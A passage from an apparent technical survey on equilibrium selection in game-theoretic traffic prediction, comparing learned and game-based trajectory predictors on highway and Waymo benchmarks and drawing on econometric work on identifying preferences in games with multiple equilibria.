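Geiger and Straehle call the second network an equilibrium refinement net. Unlike the refinements of game theory, it does not apply a requirement that could be carried over to a new game. It chooses the cells before the solver searches them, and it does not take the utilities as input. At d = 5 it could therefore keep the cell with driver 2 ahead, where the solver's best point is a collision and not an equilibrium.

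The difference is sharper in the experiments, where a single module combines the second and third networks. One part predicts which car goes first, and the other predicts a normal distribution over the merge time, with the tails cut off to discard unlikely cells. Both parts use only past motion, so the forecast of who goes first does not depend on the game. The method classifies outcomes and then uses the game only to model how the cars move once the order and merge time are given.

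That may still be a sensible division of labour. Geiger and Straehle regard the selection problem as a gap in game theory that data can fill, and they ask whether the missing information lies in the agents' preferences or elsewhere. For the two drivers at d = 0 it must lie elsewhere, because the utilities are symmetric between the two orders. The cars' current positions and speeds are obvious candidates. In the previous section, drivers who adjusted with little noise almost always finished in the order they started in. A classifier can use such facts, along with unwritten local habits.

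The drawback is that the probabilities may not adjust when circumstances change. If drivers become more cautious, the utilities imply new trajectories within each cell, but the probabilities change only if the caution shows up in past motion. A third network that used the utilities, as the formula above does, could adjust the probabilities directly. The published design allows such a network, but the experiments did not try one.

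### The highway test

Geiger and Straehle tested the system on two sets of drone recordings. One was highD, an established collection from German highways. They published the other, HEE (Highway Eagle Eye), with the paper. It covers about four hours of traffic on a 600-metre highway section with an entry lane. They kept only scenes in which one car merged from the ramp, another drove in the rightmost lane, and all other cars were too far away to matter. This left 25 scenes from highD and 23 from HEE.

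They compared two versions of their system with CS-LSTM and MFP, two neural predictors with no game. The version with a velocity prior predicts how far each driver's desired velocity differs from the current one, and keeps the difference within a sensible range. The table gives mean absolute errors in metres, for the most likely mode only:

| Method | highD, 7-second average | highD, at 7 s | HEE, 7-second average | HEE, at 7 s |
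|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory game learner | 3.6 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| With velocity prior | 2.9 | 6.1 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| CS-LSTM | 5.0 | 10.1 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| MFP | 5.2 | 9.8 | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Both versions had clearly lower errors than the neural predictors on highD, but on HEE only the version with the velocity prior did better than them. A third version, which also limits desired speeds according to the predicted merging order, lowered the average errors further, to about 2.6 and 3.1 metres.

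The paper used four-fold cross-validation, so each model trained on fewer than 20 scenes. It reports no error bars and describes the significance of the results as limited. On HEE, the system with the velocity prior beat CS-LSTM by 0.4 metres per scene, or about 9 metres summed over all 23 scenes. One or two badly predicted scenes could account for that difference. Having so few scenes also makes it hard to learn who goes first. If the merging car went first in 16 of 25 scenes, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 45% to 80%.

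The results are good evidence that built-in assumptions help when data are scarce, but weaker evidence that the game was the assumption that helped. One second ahead on highD, the game learner's error was 0.5 metres, compared with 1.4 for CS-LSTM and 1.2 for MFP. A car's position one second from now depends almost entirely on its current speed, so the neural predictors' larger errors evidently came from something simpler than interaction. The game learner's penalties on acceleration favour smooth motion whether or not another car is present. A fairer test of the game would have removed only the closeness penalty. In a similar comparison at urban intersections, described at the start, Khakpour and colleagues found only a small gain from modelling interaction.

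Scoring only the most likely mode also leaves the other modes untested. A system that always gave the second mode a probability of 1% would have scored the same as one that gave it 40%.

### An emergency stop outside the training data

The learned utilities make it possible to simulate the emergency stop from the start of the text by changing one parameter. Geiger and Straehle set the failing car's desired velocity to zero and ran the solver again. CS-LSTM has no comparable parameter. The solver returned two solutions, a full stop and a slow roll, and both look reasonable even though no car in the recordings brakes to a standstill.

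The game does not determine which of these equilibria will be played, and the authors suggest that the weighting network may help. But that network was trained on ordinary merges, where drivers on the main lane keep moving, so its output for a stopping car would be an extrapolation. No principle would support that output in the way one supports the solver's trajectories.

### Learned starting points

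Diehl and colleagues choose starting points for the solver instead of cells of a partition. In the two-driver game, for example, small uphill steps that start with driver 2 ahead keep driver 2 ahead for any d below 4. A neural network encodes the cars' past motion and the map, then outputs for each mode a goal for every car, weights for the terms of the potential, and the initial controls from which the solver starts. The solver improves all the modes in parallel, and another network assigns probabilities to the resulting trajectories. No theorem guarantees that different starting points lead to different maxima, but the potential no longer has to be concave on known regions, and lanes can curve.

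Diehl and colleagues' system gives each mode its own utilities, whereas in the trajectory game learner all modes are solutions of one game with one set of utilities. In one of their simulated left turns, a car has a higher weight on reaching its reference speed in the mode where it goes first. For the two drivers, this would be like using d = 1 in one mode and d = −1 in the other. Each mode would then be the potential maximiser of its own game, with a gap of 1.59, compared with a gap of 1 for both modes under a shared d of 0. Separate utilities represent uncertainty about which equilibrium the drivers will play as uncertainty about what they want. This is convenient for prediction but makes the inferred weights harder to interpret as preferences.

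The main test used exiD, a collection of drone recordings from German highway ramps. The task was to predict the paths of four vehicles over four seconds, on a stretch of road not in the training data. Each method was scored by its joint error, averaged over vehicles and time steps, for the best of its five predictions. The full system had an error of 0.99 metres, against 1.07 for a network with the same encoder but no game. The partition method had an error of 1.16, the same as assuming that every vehicle keeps its current velocity, even though that assumption gives only one prediction rather than five. In the partition method's most likely forecast, vehicles overlapped in 4.8% of scenes, compared with 0.8% for the full system.

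The method that performed best on 25 highD scenes barely improved on the simplest possible baseline on the larger exiD dataset. This is partly because most vehicles in exiD drive at nearly constant velocity, as Diehl and colleagues point out, so modelling interaction can do little to improve predictions.

Their own gain on exiD was fragile too. With a stronger encoder and three training runs each, the errors were 1.01 metres without the game and 1.00 with it. The gain was clearer on city driving from the Waymo dataset. Over eight seconds with two interacting vehicles, the game reduced the joint error from 3.62 to 3.10 metres with one encoder and from 3.53 to 3.03 with the other. A larger network without the game did no better, so model size does not explain the difference.

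It is less clear that the game explains the improvement, because the full system also predicts a goal for each car and the comparison network does not. On exiD, removing the goal terms raised the error from 0.99 to 1.10, which is worse than using no game. If better modelling of interaction caused the gain on Waymo, the predicted cars should also overlap less often, but the overlap rate fell slightly with one encoder and rose slightly with the other. The authors suggest that their collision check was too coarse, since it treated vehicles as circles and covered only every fifth time step.

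In most of these experiments, the solver also takes only two damped steps from the learned starting point, because more steps gave similar accuracy but took more computation. Its output therefore need not be close to an equilibrium. In a simulated left-turn task with only 1,836 training samples, the solver took 20 steps, and the joint error was 1.83 metres, compared with 6.21 metres for the network alone. As in the highway test, adding the game helped most where data were scarce.

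### Clustering forecasts around equilibria

*NashFormer* (Lidard, So et al., 2023) uses the game to check whether a set of forecasts is varied enough, rather than to produce the forecasts. Predictors usually return only about six joint trajectories, and these may be small variations on one outcome. If a driver at a junction yields 95% of the time, all six might show the driver yielding, and a planner would get no warning of the other 5%.

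Lidard and colleagues' system first learns how likely a driver is to choose each action given everyone's current state, and treats the logarithm of this probability as the driver's utility. For each candidate trajectory, it adds up these utilities over all drivers and time steps. A clustering algorithm then moves from each candidate towards nearby candidates with higher totals until it reaches a local peak. The researchers treat these peaks as local Nash equilibria and assign every forecast to the nearest one. Training adds a penalty if the forecasts cover some peaks poorly. At prediction time, the system takes one forecast from each peak before taking a second from any.

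The algorithm never checks whether one driver could gain by deviating alone, so calling the peaks equilibria depends on the assumption that the recorded drivers were playing local equilibria. A peak of summed utilities is not always an equilibrium, as in the two-driver game. This may not matter much for finding distinct outcomes, since the cars in that game are in the same order at the peak and at the equilibrium.

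On Waymo's interactive scenes, Lidard and colleagues report covering up to 33.6% more modes than a baseline. They counted modes using their own clusters, so labels that the system never used in training are a more independent check. Using these labels, they measured how evenly each forecast spread its probability over different outcomes. The measure rose from 0.142 to 0.162 for yielding, from 0.094 to 0.121 for following and from 0.086 to 0.129 for driving at close quarters.

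The extra variety slightly raised the average error of the best forecast, from 0.961 metres for the base model to 0.978 with both the training penalty and the new sampling rule. The most accurate variant, at 0.944 metres, used the sampling rule without the penalty, but it covered slightly fewer modes than the base model. MTR, a purely learned predictor with a similar architecture, had a lower error than any of these models, at 0.913 metres.

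### Driving benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

The Waymo benchmark for interacting pairs ranks predictors by mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a predictor gives high confidence to the outcome that occurs and low confidence to the others. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) presents a recent learned predictor and follows the benchmark's 2025 rules, with six joint predictions per scene. Distance errors count only the best of the six, regardless of the confidence the predictor gave it, so selection matters much more for mAP than for distance.

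Game-based predictors do well on distance and poorly on mAP. The best-known one, GameFormer, uses level-k reasoning instead of Nash equilibrium. It predicts each agent's motion in several rounds, and in each round an agent responds to what the others were predicted to do in the round before. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy*, improve it by measuring how spread out an agent's predicted paths are and leaving the agent out of later rounds once the spread is small. They report these results for pairs of agents over eight seconds:

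| Predictor | Average error | Final error | Miss rate | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR (no game) | 0.918 m | 2.063 m | 0.441 | 0.204 |
| GameFormer | 0.918 m | 1.979 m | 0.475 | 0.121 |
| GameFormer with trajectory entropy | 0.909 m | 1.967 m | 0.464 | 0.123 |

The improved GameFormer had the lowest distance errors of all the predictors compared, but its mAP was far below that of MTR (2022). The comparison in *RetroMotion* (2025) shows the same pattern. GameFormer has an mAP of 0.138, while RetroMotion, which has no game, reaches 0.180 even when it only combines separate forecasts for each agent. The final error of these combined forecasts is slightly higher than GameFormer's, at 2.01 metres compared with 1.94. RetroMotion's full joint version does significantly better than the combined forecasts, and its mAP is within one percentage point of three other learned predictors. Modelling agents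 jointly clearly helps, but a second network stage can do this without using utilities or equilibria.

GameFormer's low mAP could come from how it learns confidences rather than from its use of a game. Still, these results give no evidence that game-theoretic reasoning helps predict which outcome will occur.

Games have a better chance of helping in planning, because the planner controls one of the cars. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a game to an existing predictor and planner. The predictor supplies five possible trajectories for each surrounding vehicle, and the planner supplies 128 for the self-driving car. Each candidate trajectory starts with a weight. The method goes through the vehicles in turn and multiplies the weight of each candidate by exp(cR), where R is a reward for progress and comfort minus penalties for coming close to the others' likely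 trajectories. The factor c, between 0 and 1, is the estimated probability that the game explains that vehicle's recent motion better than the original predictor does. Increasing a candidate's reward by 1 multiplies its weight by a further 2.7 when c = 1, but only by a further 1.1 when c = 0.1. The forecast for a vehicle that doesn't behave as the game predicts therefore stays close to the original.

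The fairest comparison is with SPDM, the planner that supplies the 128 candidates, which can also choose among them without a game. Simulators replay each scene with the planner in control and give it a score out of 100. With surrounding traffic driven by a learned model of human behaviour, the results were:

| Test | With the game | SPDM alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changes in dense or complex traffic | 70.0 | 63.4 |
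| Hard scenes | 75.7 | 75.0 |
| Random scenes | 86.5 | 89.5 |
| Standard validation scenes | 87.4 | 88.5 |

The game improved scores where the car had to negotiate for space and slightly lowered them in routine driving. The lane-change test has only 30 scenes, so its 6.6-point gain equals two scenes going from 0 to 100. The advantage also depends on how the simulated traffic behaves. When simple rules controlled the other vehicles, the same method scored 81.2 on lane changes, compared with 84.1 for SPDM. A version that first filtered the candidates with constant-velocity forecasts scored 84.5.

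Getting close to equilibrium made little difference. On random scenes with rule-based traffic, the first round of updates raised the score from 61.9 to 89.9, and the next nine raised it only to 90.9. The first gain overstates the value of responding to others, because before any updates all the car's candidates have equal weight, which leads it to choose a slow and cautious one. Distelzweig and colleagues always stop after a fixed number of rounds and do not check whether the weights have converged.

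When they replaced the separate forecasts with GameFormer's joint ones, the score on the full set of complex scenes fell from 55.6 to 49.4. They argue that a joint forecast already fixes how the interaction is resolved, while separate forecasts let the planner choose the resolution that suits its own car. The two predictors also differ in other ways, however. Choosing equilibria this way may help when advising the planner's car, but a forecaster who did the same would predict that the other drivers always do what suits that car.

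*Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025) applies potential functions to intersections without traffic lights. A network outputs the vehicles' motions and weights for their driving styles, and a solver then improves the potential one vehicle at a time. The improved trajectories guide the network's further training. The potential is bounded and never gets worse during these updates, so its value converges. Which equilibrium the vehicles approach depends on the network's starting motions, so training the network amounts to learning which one to select without listing the equilibria.

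Another option is to change the order of moves in the model. According to *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)*, Nash equilibrium suits simultaneous negotiation, while a leader-follower model suits cases where one driver visibly commits first. Commitment removes much of the uncertainty about which equilibrium to expect, but a forecaster then has to predict who will commit.

The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) still lists equilibrium selection as a problem, and notes that small changes in reward weights can turn yielding into aggressive merging. It suggests differentiable game solvers with utilities learned from driving data as a future direction, which is close to what Geiger and Straehle built. It also calls for tests of whether game-based agents select equilibria realistically in situations unlike their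 training data. The emergency stop is such a situation, but there were no recordings of real drivers to compare with the solver's two solutions.

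## Inferring preferences when several equilibria fit the data

The trajectory game learner infers drivers' utilities, but it is trained only to predict their positions accurately. Different utilities can imply the same positions but different responses to a change in conditions. Economists call a parameter identified if only one value of it would fit an unlimited amount of data. In a game with several equilibria, the rule that selects among them is also unknown, and its effects can be hard to distinguish from those of the players' preferences.

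### One gap, many preferences

Suppose every recording shows driver 1 at 0.5 and driver 2 at −0.5. An equilibrium with driver 1 ahead by g satisfies (g − d)(g + 1)² = θ, so a gap of 1 requires only that

θ = 4(1 − d).

This line runs from θ = 4, d = 0, where the drivers avoid each other strongly and want the same position, to θ = 0, d = 1, where they don't mind being close and driver 1 prefers to be 1 ahead. Identical recordings can't distinguish these cases, however many there are.

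Now suppose driver 1 brakes for an obstacle, which moves its preferred position back by 0.6. If driver 1 stays ahead, the predictions are:

| θ | d | Gap before braking | Gap after braking | Driver 2 ahead, before braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.73 | Nash equilibrium |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.64 | local equilibrium only |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | not an equilibrium |

Driver 2 drops back by 0.17 to make room when θ = 4, but does nothing when θ = 0. If the preferred position moves back by 1 instead, the model with θ = 0 predicts that the cars collide, while the model with θ = 4 predicts that they stay apart whichever goes first.

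The last column shows that the same recordings can be explained by either preferences or selection. If θ = 0 and d = 1, driver 1 always goes first because no other equilibrium exists. If θ = 4 and d = 0, only a selection rule can explain why driver 1 always goes first.

### Observations that would help

Observing the drivers in the other order would help. If driver 2 is sometimes ahead by h and the utilities are the same in both cases, then (h + d)(h + 1)² = θ also holds, and we have two equations for the two unknowns, θ and d. If h is 1, then θ = 4 and d = 0. If h is 0.79, then θ is about 3.2 and d is about 0.2. Having several equilibria can therefore make utilities easier to infer, as de Paula (2012) notes in *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria*. Diehl and colleagues' system loses this advantage because it allows each mode to have its own utilities.

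A change that affects only one driver also helps. If driver 1's preferred position is known to have moved back by 0.6, the new gap determines θ. One could instead watch each driver on an empty road to learn d, then calculate θ from a single encounter. This assumes that drivers want the same thing in traffic as alone.

Observed equilibria don't determine the overall scale of the utilities, because doubling every term leaves the equilibria unchanged. The two-driver game avoids this problem by fixing the weight on preferred positions at 1. The scale does matter for noisy selection rules, because the odds of selecting one equilibrium over another depend on the difference in their potentials.

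### The two pedestrians

Geiger and Straehle prove a partial identification result for their pedestrian crossing. Each pedestrian i has a preferred speed s_i and a weight w_i on keeping to it, and the weight on closeness is fixed. An observer sees only the two walking speeds, a1 and a2. If pedestrian 1 crosses first and the solution is in the interior of its cell, setting the derivatives of the potential to zero gives

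s1 = a1 − p2/(2w1D²)

s2 = a2 + p1/(2w2D²)

where p1 and p2 are the starting distances and D = p2a1 − p1a2. If the weights are known, each pair of observed speeds therefore implies exactly one pair of preferred speeds.

Two observed speeds cannot determine all four parameters, a preferred speed and a weight for each pedestrian. In the earlier example, with starting distances of 10 and 8 metres, pedestrian 1 walked at 1.71 metres per second and pedestrian 2 at 1.01. With both weights set to 1, the formulas correctly give each a preferred speed of 1.4. With both set to 2, they give about 1.56 and 1.21. The same walk could come from two people with the same preferred speed who adjusted a lot, or from a faster and a slower walker who adjusted less.

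The result excludes cell boundaries, where even fewer parameters can be recovered. In the two-driver game, the best point in the cell with driver 2 ahead is (0, 0) whenever d ≥ θ, so observing that point would show only that d ≥ θ.

A recorded highway trajectory contains far more numbers than the model has parameters, so comparing the two counts does not rule out identifying the parameters from the trajectory. Geiger and Straehle describe the general question of identifiability as difficult and leave it open.

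### When probabilities sum to more than one

Economists met the same selection problem when studying which firms enter a market, although those games have discrete actions. Suppose each of two firms is, independently of the other, equally likely to be always unprofitable, profitable only without a competitor, or profitable with or without one. In one ninth of markets, both firms are profitable only without a competitor, so either could be the one that enters.

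If we ignore randomised strategies, neither firm enters with probability 1/9, and both enter with probability 1/9. For each firm, entering alone is the only equilibrium with probability 3/9. In the remaining 1/9 of cases, either firm entering alone is an equilibrium, and counting these cases towards both outcomes makes the total probability 10/9. Maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting a model, chooses the parameters that make the data most probable, so it requires a proper probability for every outcome. Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, calls a model with this ambiguity incomplete.

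One could complete the model by assuming a selection rule, but *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2022) warns that an ad hoc rule may misspecify the model. Bresnahan and Reiss instead predicted the number of firms that enter, which is the same in every equilibrium of this example. For the two drivers at d = 0, the equivalent would be to fit the gap between them and ignore who is ahead. This works only because the gap is the same whoever is ahead, which is no longer true when d is nonzero.

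Tamer showed that the utilities can be identified without a selection rule. One way is to find a variable that affects only firm 1's profit and varies widely. When its value is so unfavourable that firm 1 never enters, firm 2 effectively decides alone, so we can infer its profits from its choices, just as we can infer a driver's preferences from how they drive on an empty road.

### Bounds without a selection rule

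*Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets* (Ciliberto and Tamer, 2009) leaves equilibrium selection unspecified and uses bounds on the probability of each outcome. In the example, firm 1 enters alone in at least 3/9 of markets and at most 4/9. If it enters alone in 40% of observed markets, the assumed profits fit the data if firm 1 is the entrant in 60% of ambiguous markets. If the observed share is 50%, the assumed profits can't fit the data under any selection rule.

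They applied this to 2,742 US airline markets, each a pair of airports, with four individual carriers and two groups of smaller ones as players. For each candidate set of parameters, they simulated the unobserved part of profits and listed the equilibria. An outcome's probability had to be at least the share of simulations in which it was the only equilibrium and at most the share in which it was an equilibrium. They kept the parameters for which these bounds were consistent with the observed frequencies. The rule for selecting among equilibria could differ from market to market.

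When the model let carriers differ in how much they hurt competitors, 52% of markets had equilibria with different numbers of carriers, so counting entrants would not have been enough. The interval for the effect of distance on entry also fell from [4.4, 7.0] to [0.1, 1.0]. The assumption that all carriers hurt competitors equally, made for convenience, had evidently distorted the inferred profits.

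This caution makes predictions less definite. Ciliberto and Tamer simulated the repeal of the Wright Amendment, which restricted flights from Dallas Love airport. In their model, equilibrium selection does not affect whether a market has no service at all, so they could predict that the probability of no service would fall by about 0.64. But for Southwest they could say only that it might serve as many as 47% of the new markets. They also worried that the method might overstate the effects of repeal.

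The method still assumes that firms play an equilibrium and that the unobserved part of profits follows a distribution of known form. The bounds also do not guarantee a good fit. In the version that allows competitive effects to differ, the observed outcome was among the model's equilibria only about a third of the time.

If two drivers' utilities are known and either driver going first is an equilibrium, the probability that driver 1 goes first could be anything from 0 to 1. A more precise forecast requires a model of equilibrium selection.

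### Estimating the selection rule

Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2007), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, model equilibrium selection by giving each equilibrium a score based on its features, such as whether it maximises the players' joint payoff. The probability of selecting an equilibrium is proportional to the exponential of its score. They estimate the weights on these features together with the utilities, so the estimated model can simulate a single outcome, including after a change in policy.

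This requires finding every equilibrium, which took up to 20 minutes for a single game with five players and two actions each. To avoid repeating the search, they sample utilities once, solve those games, and reweight the results whenever the parameters change.

Bajari, Hong and Ryan applied the method to contractors deciding whether to bid on highway projects in California. In the published version (2010), they find that an equilibrium is more likely to occur if it maximises joint profits, has a higher product of payoffs, involves randomising, or is not worse for everyone than another equilibrium. The working paper's features did not include the potential, so the study does not test the potential-maximiser rule directly. But it suggests that joint profit, which the potential ignores, can matter for selection.

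The method needs strong assumptions to separate utilities from selection. With two players and two actions each, there are three independent outcome frequencies in each situation but four unknown payoffs, so the payoffs are not identified even if the selection rule is known. If each player has a variable that takes K values and affects only its own payoffs, there are 3K² frequencies and 4K payoffs. With K = 2, there are 12 frequencies for 8 payoffs, which leaves some information for estimating selection. This works only if the selection rule is simple enough not to need a new parameter for every combination of the two variables' values.

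### Why a fitted rule may not transfer

In one of their identification results, Bajari and colleagues also assume that selection depends only on the players' utilities, and that it stays the same when all the utilities are multiplied by the same positive number. Traffic can easily violate the first assumption. Suppose drivers have the same utilities at two on-ramps, but a sign at one gives priority to the main lane. A selection rule fitted at the ramp with the sign would predict that main-lane drivers usually go first at the other ramp too, even if drivers there take turns.

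The second assumption rules out selection rules that depend on the absolute difference in potential, such as the simple formula used earlier to weight the two drivers' equilibria. If everything at stake doubles, that formula favours the better equilibrium more strongly. Testing whether people do the same requires recordings from situations with different stakes.

A change can also create a choice between equilibria that nobody faced in the data. At θ = 4 and d = 5, the only equilibrium has driver 1 ahead, so recordings made there contain no information about how drivers choose between equilibria. If a new road layout lowers d to 0.5, both orders become equilibria, and a rule fitted to the old recordings might predict with great confidence that driver 1 will go first.

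### Bayesian inverse games

Inferring utilities from behaviour by assuming that the agents play an equilibrium is called solving an inverse game. Maximum likelihood returns one best-fitting set of utilities, even when many fit equally well. For the two drivers, it would return an arbitrary point on the line θ = 4(1 − d), perhaps the one nearest to where the search began. A Bayesian method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible utilities, and updates it to a posterior using the observed behaviour. If the two ends of the line were equally likely beforehand, they remain equally likely after an observed gap of 1, and a planner can prepare for both.

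*Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) learns both distributions with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained to compress and reconstruct data. The first network turns a car's recent motion, and optionally a camera image, into a normal distribution over hidden variables. The second turns a draw from that distribution into utilities. A game solver then computes an equilibrium for those utilities. Training adjusts the networks to bring this equilibrium closer to the observed motion, using implicit differentiation to pass the error back through the solver. The training data don't need labels for the drivers' goals. Once trained, the system can draw 1,000 possible sets of utilities in about 7 milliseconds without solving any games.

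In one simulation, one car follows another in a single lane, and the method infers the rear driver's desired speed, which is usually near either 6 or 14 metres per second. If the front car is faster, the rear driver can travel at the desired speed, and the posterior is narrow. If the front car is slower, the rear driver is stuck behind it, so the observed speed gives little information about the desired one. The posterior then stays broad with two peaks, close to the prior. The system could learn that prior because the rear driver was free to choose a speed in many of the 20,000 training examples. If every rear driver had been stuck, the prior would have been uncertain too.

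In the main test, a robot car meets an oncoming car that will either go straight or turn left across its path. Jain and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated encounters. They counted a collision whenever the cars came closer than they ever did when the robot knew the other car's goal. When the other car turned left, the collision rates were:

| How the robot estimates the other car's goal | Other car arrives first | Robot arrives first |
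|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Most probable goal under the posterior | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood, random starting guess | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, starting guess from the prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| Random draw from the prior | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Maximum likelihood was barely safer than ignoring the other car's behaviour. Before that car reached the intersection, going straight and turning left explained its motion about equally well, so the estimate was close to arbitrary. Most of the improvement came from the Bayesian inference itself, since planning for only the most probable goal was nearly as safe as planning for the full posterior. The rates in the first column match whole numbers of collisions in 129 encounters, so 0.78% probably represents one collision.

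Images can provide information about a driver's plans that motion doesn't. In one test, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, so the image worked like a turn signal. Adding it lowered the collision rate from 1.57% to 0.0% when the other car turned left and arrived first. In another test, a height limit kept trucks from turning left, while cars could turn left or go straight. For left-turning cars, adding the image lowered the rate from 1.73% to 0.58%. Each drop probably represents about two collisions. The clearer benefit was that the robot steered less when an image showed early on that the other car would go straight. Like a selection rule, though, such a cue may fail elsewhere, for example at an intersection with no height limit.

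All these tests were simulations in which the other car chose its moves by solving the same kind of game that the method assumes. The solver returns only one equilibrium for each set of utilities, so the method can't represent which equilibrium the drivers select separately from their preferences. Suppose two drivers with θ = 4 and d = 0 each go first half the time, but the solver always puts driver 1 ahead when both orders are possible. To explain the recordings in which driver 2 goes first, the method would have to infer different preferences, such as θ = 0 and d = −1, which would imply that these drivers don't mind being close.

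## When interacting agents depart from Nash equilibrium

Methods that infer agents' preferences by assuming equilibrium work only if the agents played one. Suppose two drivers both want position 0 and want to stay apart, but end up side by side at 0.5. An observer who assumes equilibrium will conclude that they prefer 0.5 and don't mind colliding. Agents can fail to reach an equilibrium even when each competently pursues its own interests.

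### What the prediction assumes

The argument for predicting that agents will play a Nash equilibrium has five premises:

- Each agent maximises a utility that stays the same throughout the interaction.
- Each agent correctly expects what the others will do.
- If there are several equilibria, all the agents expect the same one.
- Each agent commits to a whole plan at the start.
- The utilities in the model are the agents' real utilities.

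Correct expectations already imply that everyone expects the same equilibrium. The premise of a shared equilibrium is still listed separately because it can fail even among agents who reason perfectly. Commitment matters only for open-loop games, which include most of the trajectory models described so far.

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) showed in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* that if every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium, since each one is a best response to the rest. Players don't have to know the others' payoffs, or even that the others are rational. But it is a strong assumption that a driver knows what another driver is about to do, and the result does not explain where that knowledge comes from.

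Aumann and Brandenburger treat the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium as players' beliefs about each other's choices, while each player chooses a definite action. With two players, these beliefs form an equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's beliefs. With three or more, the result also requires a common prior, meaning that the players' beliefs differ only because their information differs. Their beliefs must also be common knowledge, so that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by accident. The survey *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* expresses dissatisfaction with such justifications, partly because of doubts about the common prior.

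Agents' beliefs can be in equilibrium even when their actions are not. Suppose each driver in the two-driver game with θ = 4 and d = 0 can choose only 0.5 or −0.5. If each thinks the other is equally likely to choose either, both options have the same expected utility, so the beliefs are in equilibrium. But if the drivers do choose at random, they will pick the same position half the time.

### Two drivers who both expect to go first

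Suppose the drivers can again choose any position. The two equilibria are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). If driver 1 expects the first and driver 2 expects the second, both play 0.5. The gap is then 0, and each driver gets −0.25 − 4 = −4.25 instead of −2.25, even though each has maximised the correct utility given what it expected and has followed an equilibrium. If each expects the other to go first, both play −0.5 and collide, with the same utilities.

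Being cautious doesn't necessarily help. A driver who thinks the other is equally likely to be at 0.5 or −0.5 does best at 0, where the expected utility is about −2.67, compared with about −3.05 at the best position in front of both. But if both drivers reason this way, they collide at 0 and get −4 each.

Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem. If each player follows a different equilibrium, the resulting pair of strategies is still an equilibrium with the same payoffs. In games like the drivers', something has to make one equilibrium stand out to everybody. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) formalises this by giving each equilibrium a salience score, which can also serve as a probability. The scores have to come from something other than the utilities, such as a convention that cars in the main lane go first.

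### Payoff changes that should not matter

A game with only one equilibrium has no selection problem, so it tests the other premises more directly. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), Goeree and Holt paired games in which people play close to equilibrium with versions in which they don't. The subjects were economics students, who played each game once for money.

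In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, but the player who claimed less also gets a bonus R, taken from the other player's payment. When R is above 1, each player earns more by claiming slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180.

Fifty subjects each made one claim with a penalty of R = 180 and another with R = 5. When R was 180, close to 80% chose the equilibrium claim, and the average claim was 201. When R was 5, roughly the same share claimed the maximum of 300, and the average was 280. If the other player claims 300, undercutting by one cent gains 179 cents when R is 180 but only 4 when R is 5. The equilibrium is the same in both cases because it depends on whether a player gains by deviating, not on how much.

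Practice does not always lead people to the equilibrium. Goeree and Holt also report a repeated version with changing partners and claims between 80 and 200, where the equilibrium is 80. With a penalty of 5, average claims rose from about 180 in the first period to 195 in the last three. With a penalty of 80, they ended at 81.

Goeree and Holt's matching-pennies games show a similar problem. The row player wins if the choices match, the column player wins if they differ, and winning pays 80 cents while losing pays 40. Both sides chose each option about half the time, as the equilibrium predicts. Goeree and Holt then raised the row player's payoff for one of the two matches from 80 cents to 320. In equilibrium the row player should still choose each option half the time, because those probabilities have to keep the column player indifferent, and the column player's payoffs have not changed.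 But 96% of row players chose the option with the large prize. Only 16% of column players chose the option that would let the row player win it, close to the 12.5% the equilibrium predicts.

For a broader test than these hand-picked games, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, generated 2,416 two-player games with two actions each. They collected 93,460 decisions from 4,900 people, who received no feedback between games. They scored each theory's accuracy on a scale from 0% (random guessing) to 100% (a neural network trained on the same data). Nash equilibrium scored 24%, while a model that combined noisy choice, risk aversion and one step of reasoning about the other player scored 82%.

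Better equilibrium selection would not close this gap. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) allowed for errors and gave Nash equilibrium an unfair advantage by picking, after the fact, the equilibrium that best fitted the observed choices. Nash equilibrium still predicted significantly worse than the best behavioural model on all but four data sets.

Both studies concern people playing unfamiliar games for the first time. Drivers have merged thousands of times and can see each other, so they probably predict each other's actions better. The results give more reason to doubt equilibrium predictions in situations that drivers rarely meet, such as a car stopping beside an on-ramp.

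### Markets that miss the equilibrium in both directions

The earlier Cournot duopoly has only one equilibrium, in which each firm produces 4. Laboratory markets of this kind still depart from equilibrium. Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler reported in 2004 that duopolies colluded to some extent. Markets with three firms produced close to the equilibrium quantity, and those with four or five produced about that much or more.

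Collusion is tempting because if both firms produce only 3, each earns 18, which is more than at equilibrium. It is unstable in a single round because a firm that raises its output to 4.5 while its rival stays at 3 earns 20.25. But firms that meet repeatedly can punish such a deviation in later rounds.

One explanation for the opposite drift is imitation. As long as the price is above cost, the firm that produces more earns more, because both get the same margin per unit. Firms that copy the most successful rival therefore keep raising output, stopping only when each produces 6 and profit is zero. They go past the Nash equilibrium because they compare their profit with their rival's rather than with what they could have earned by producing a different amount.

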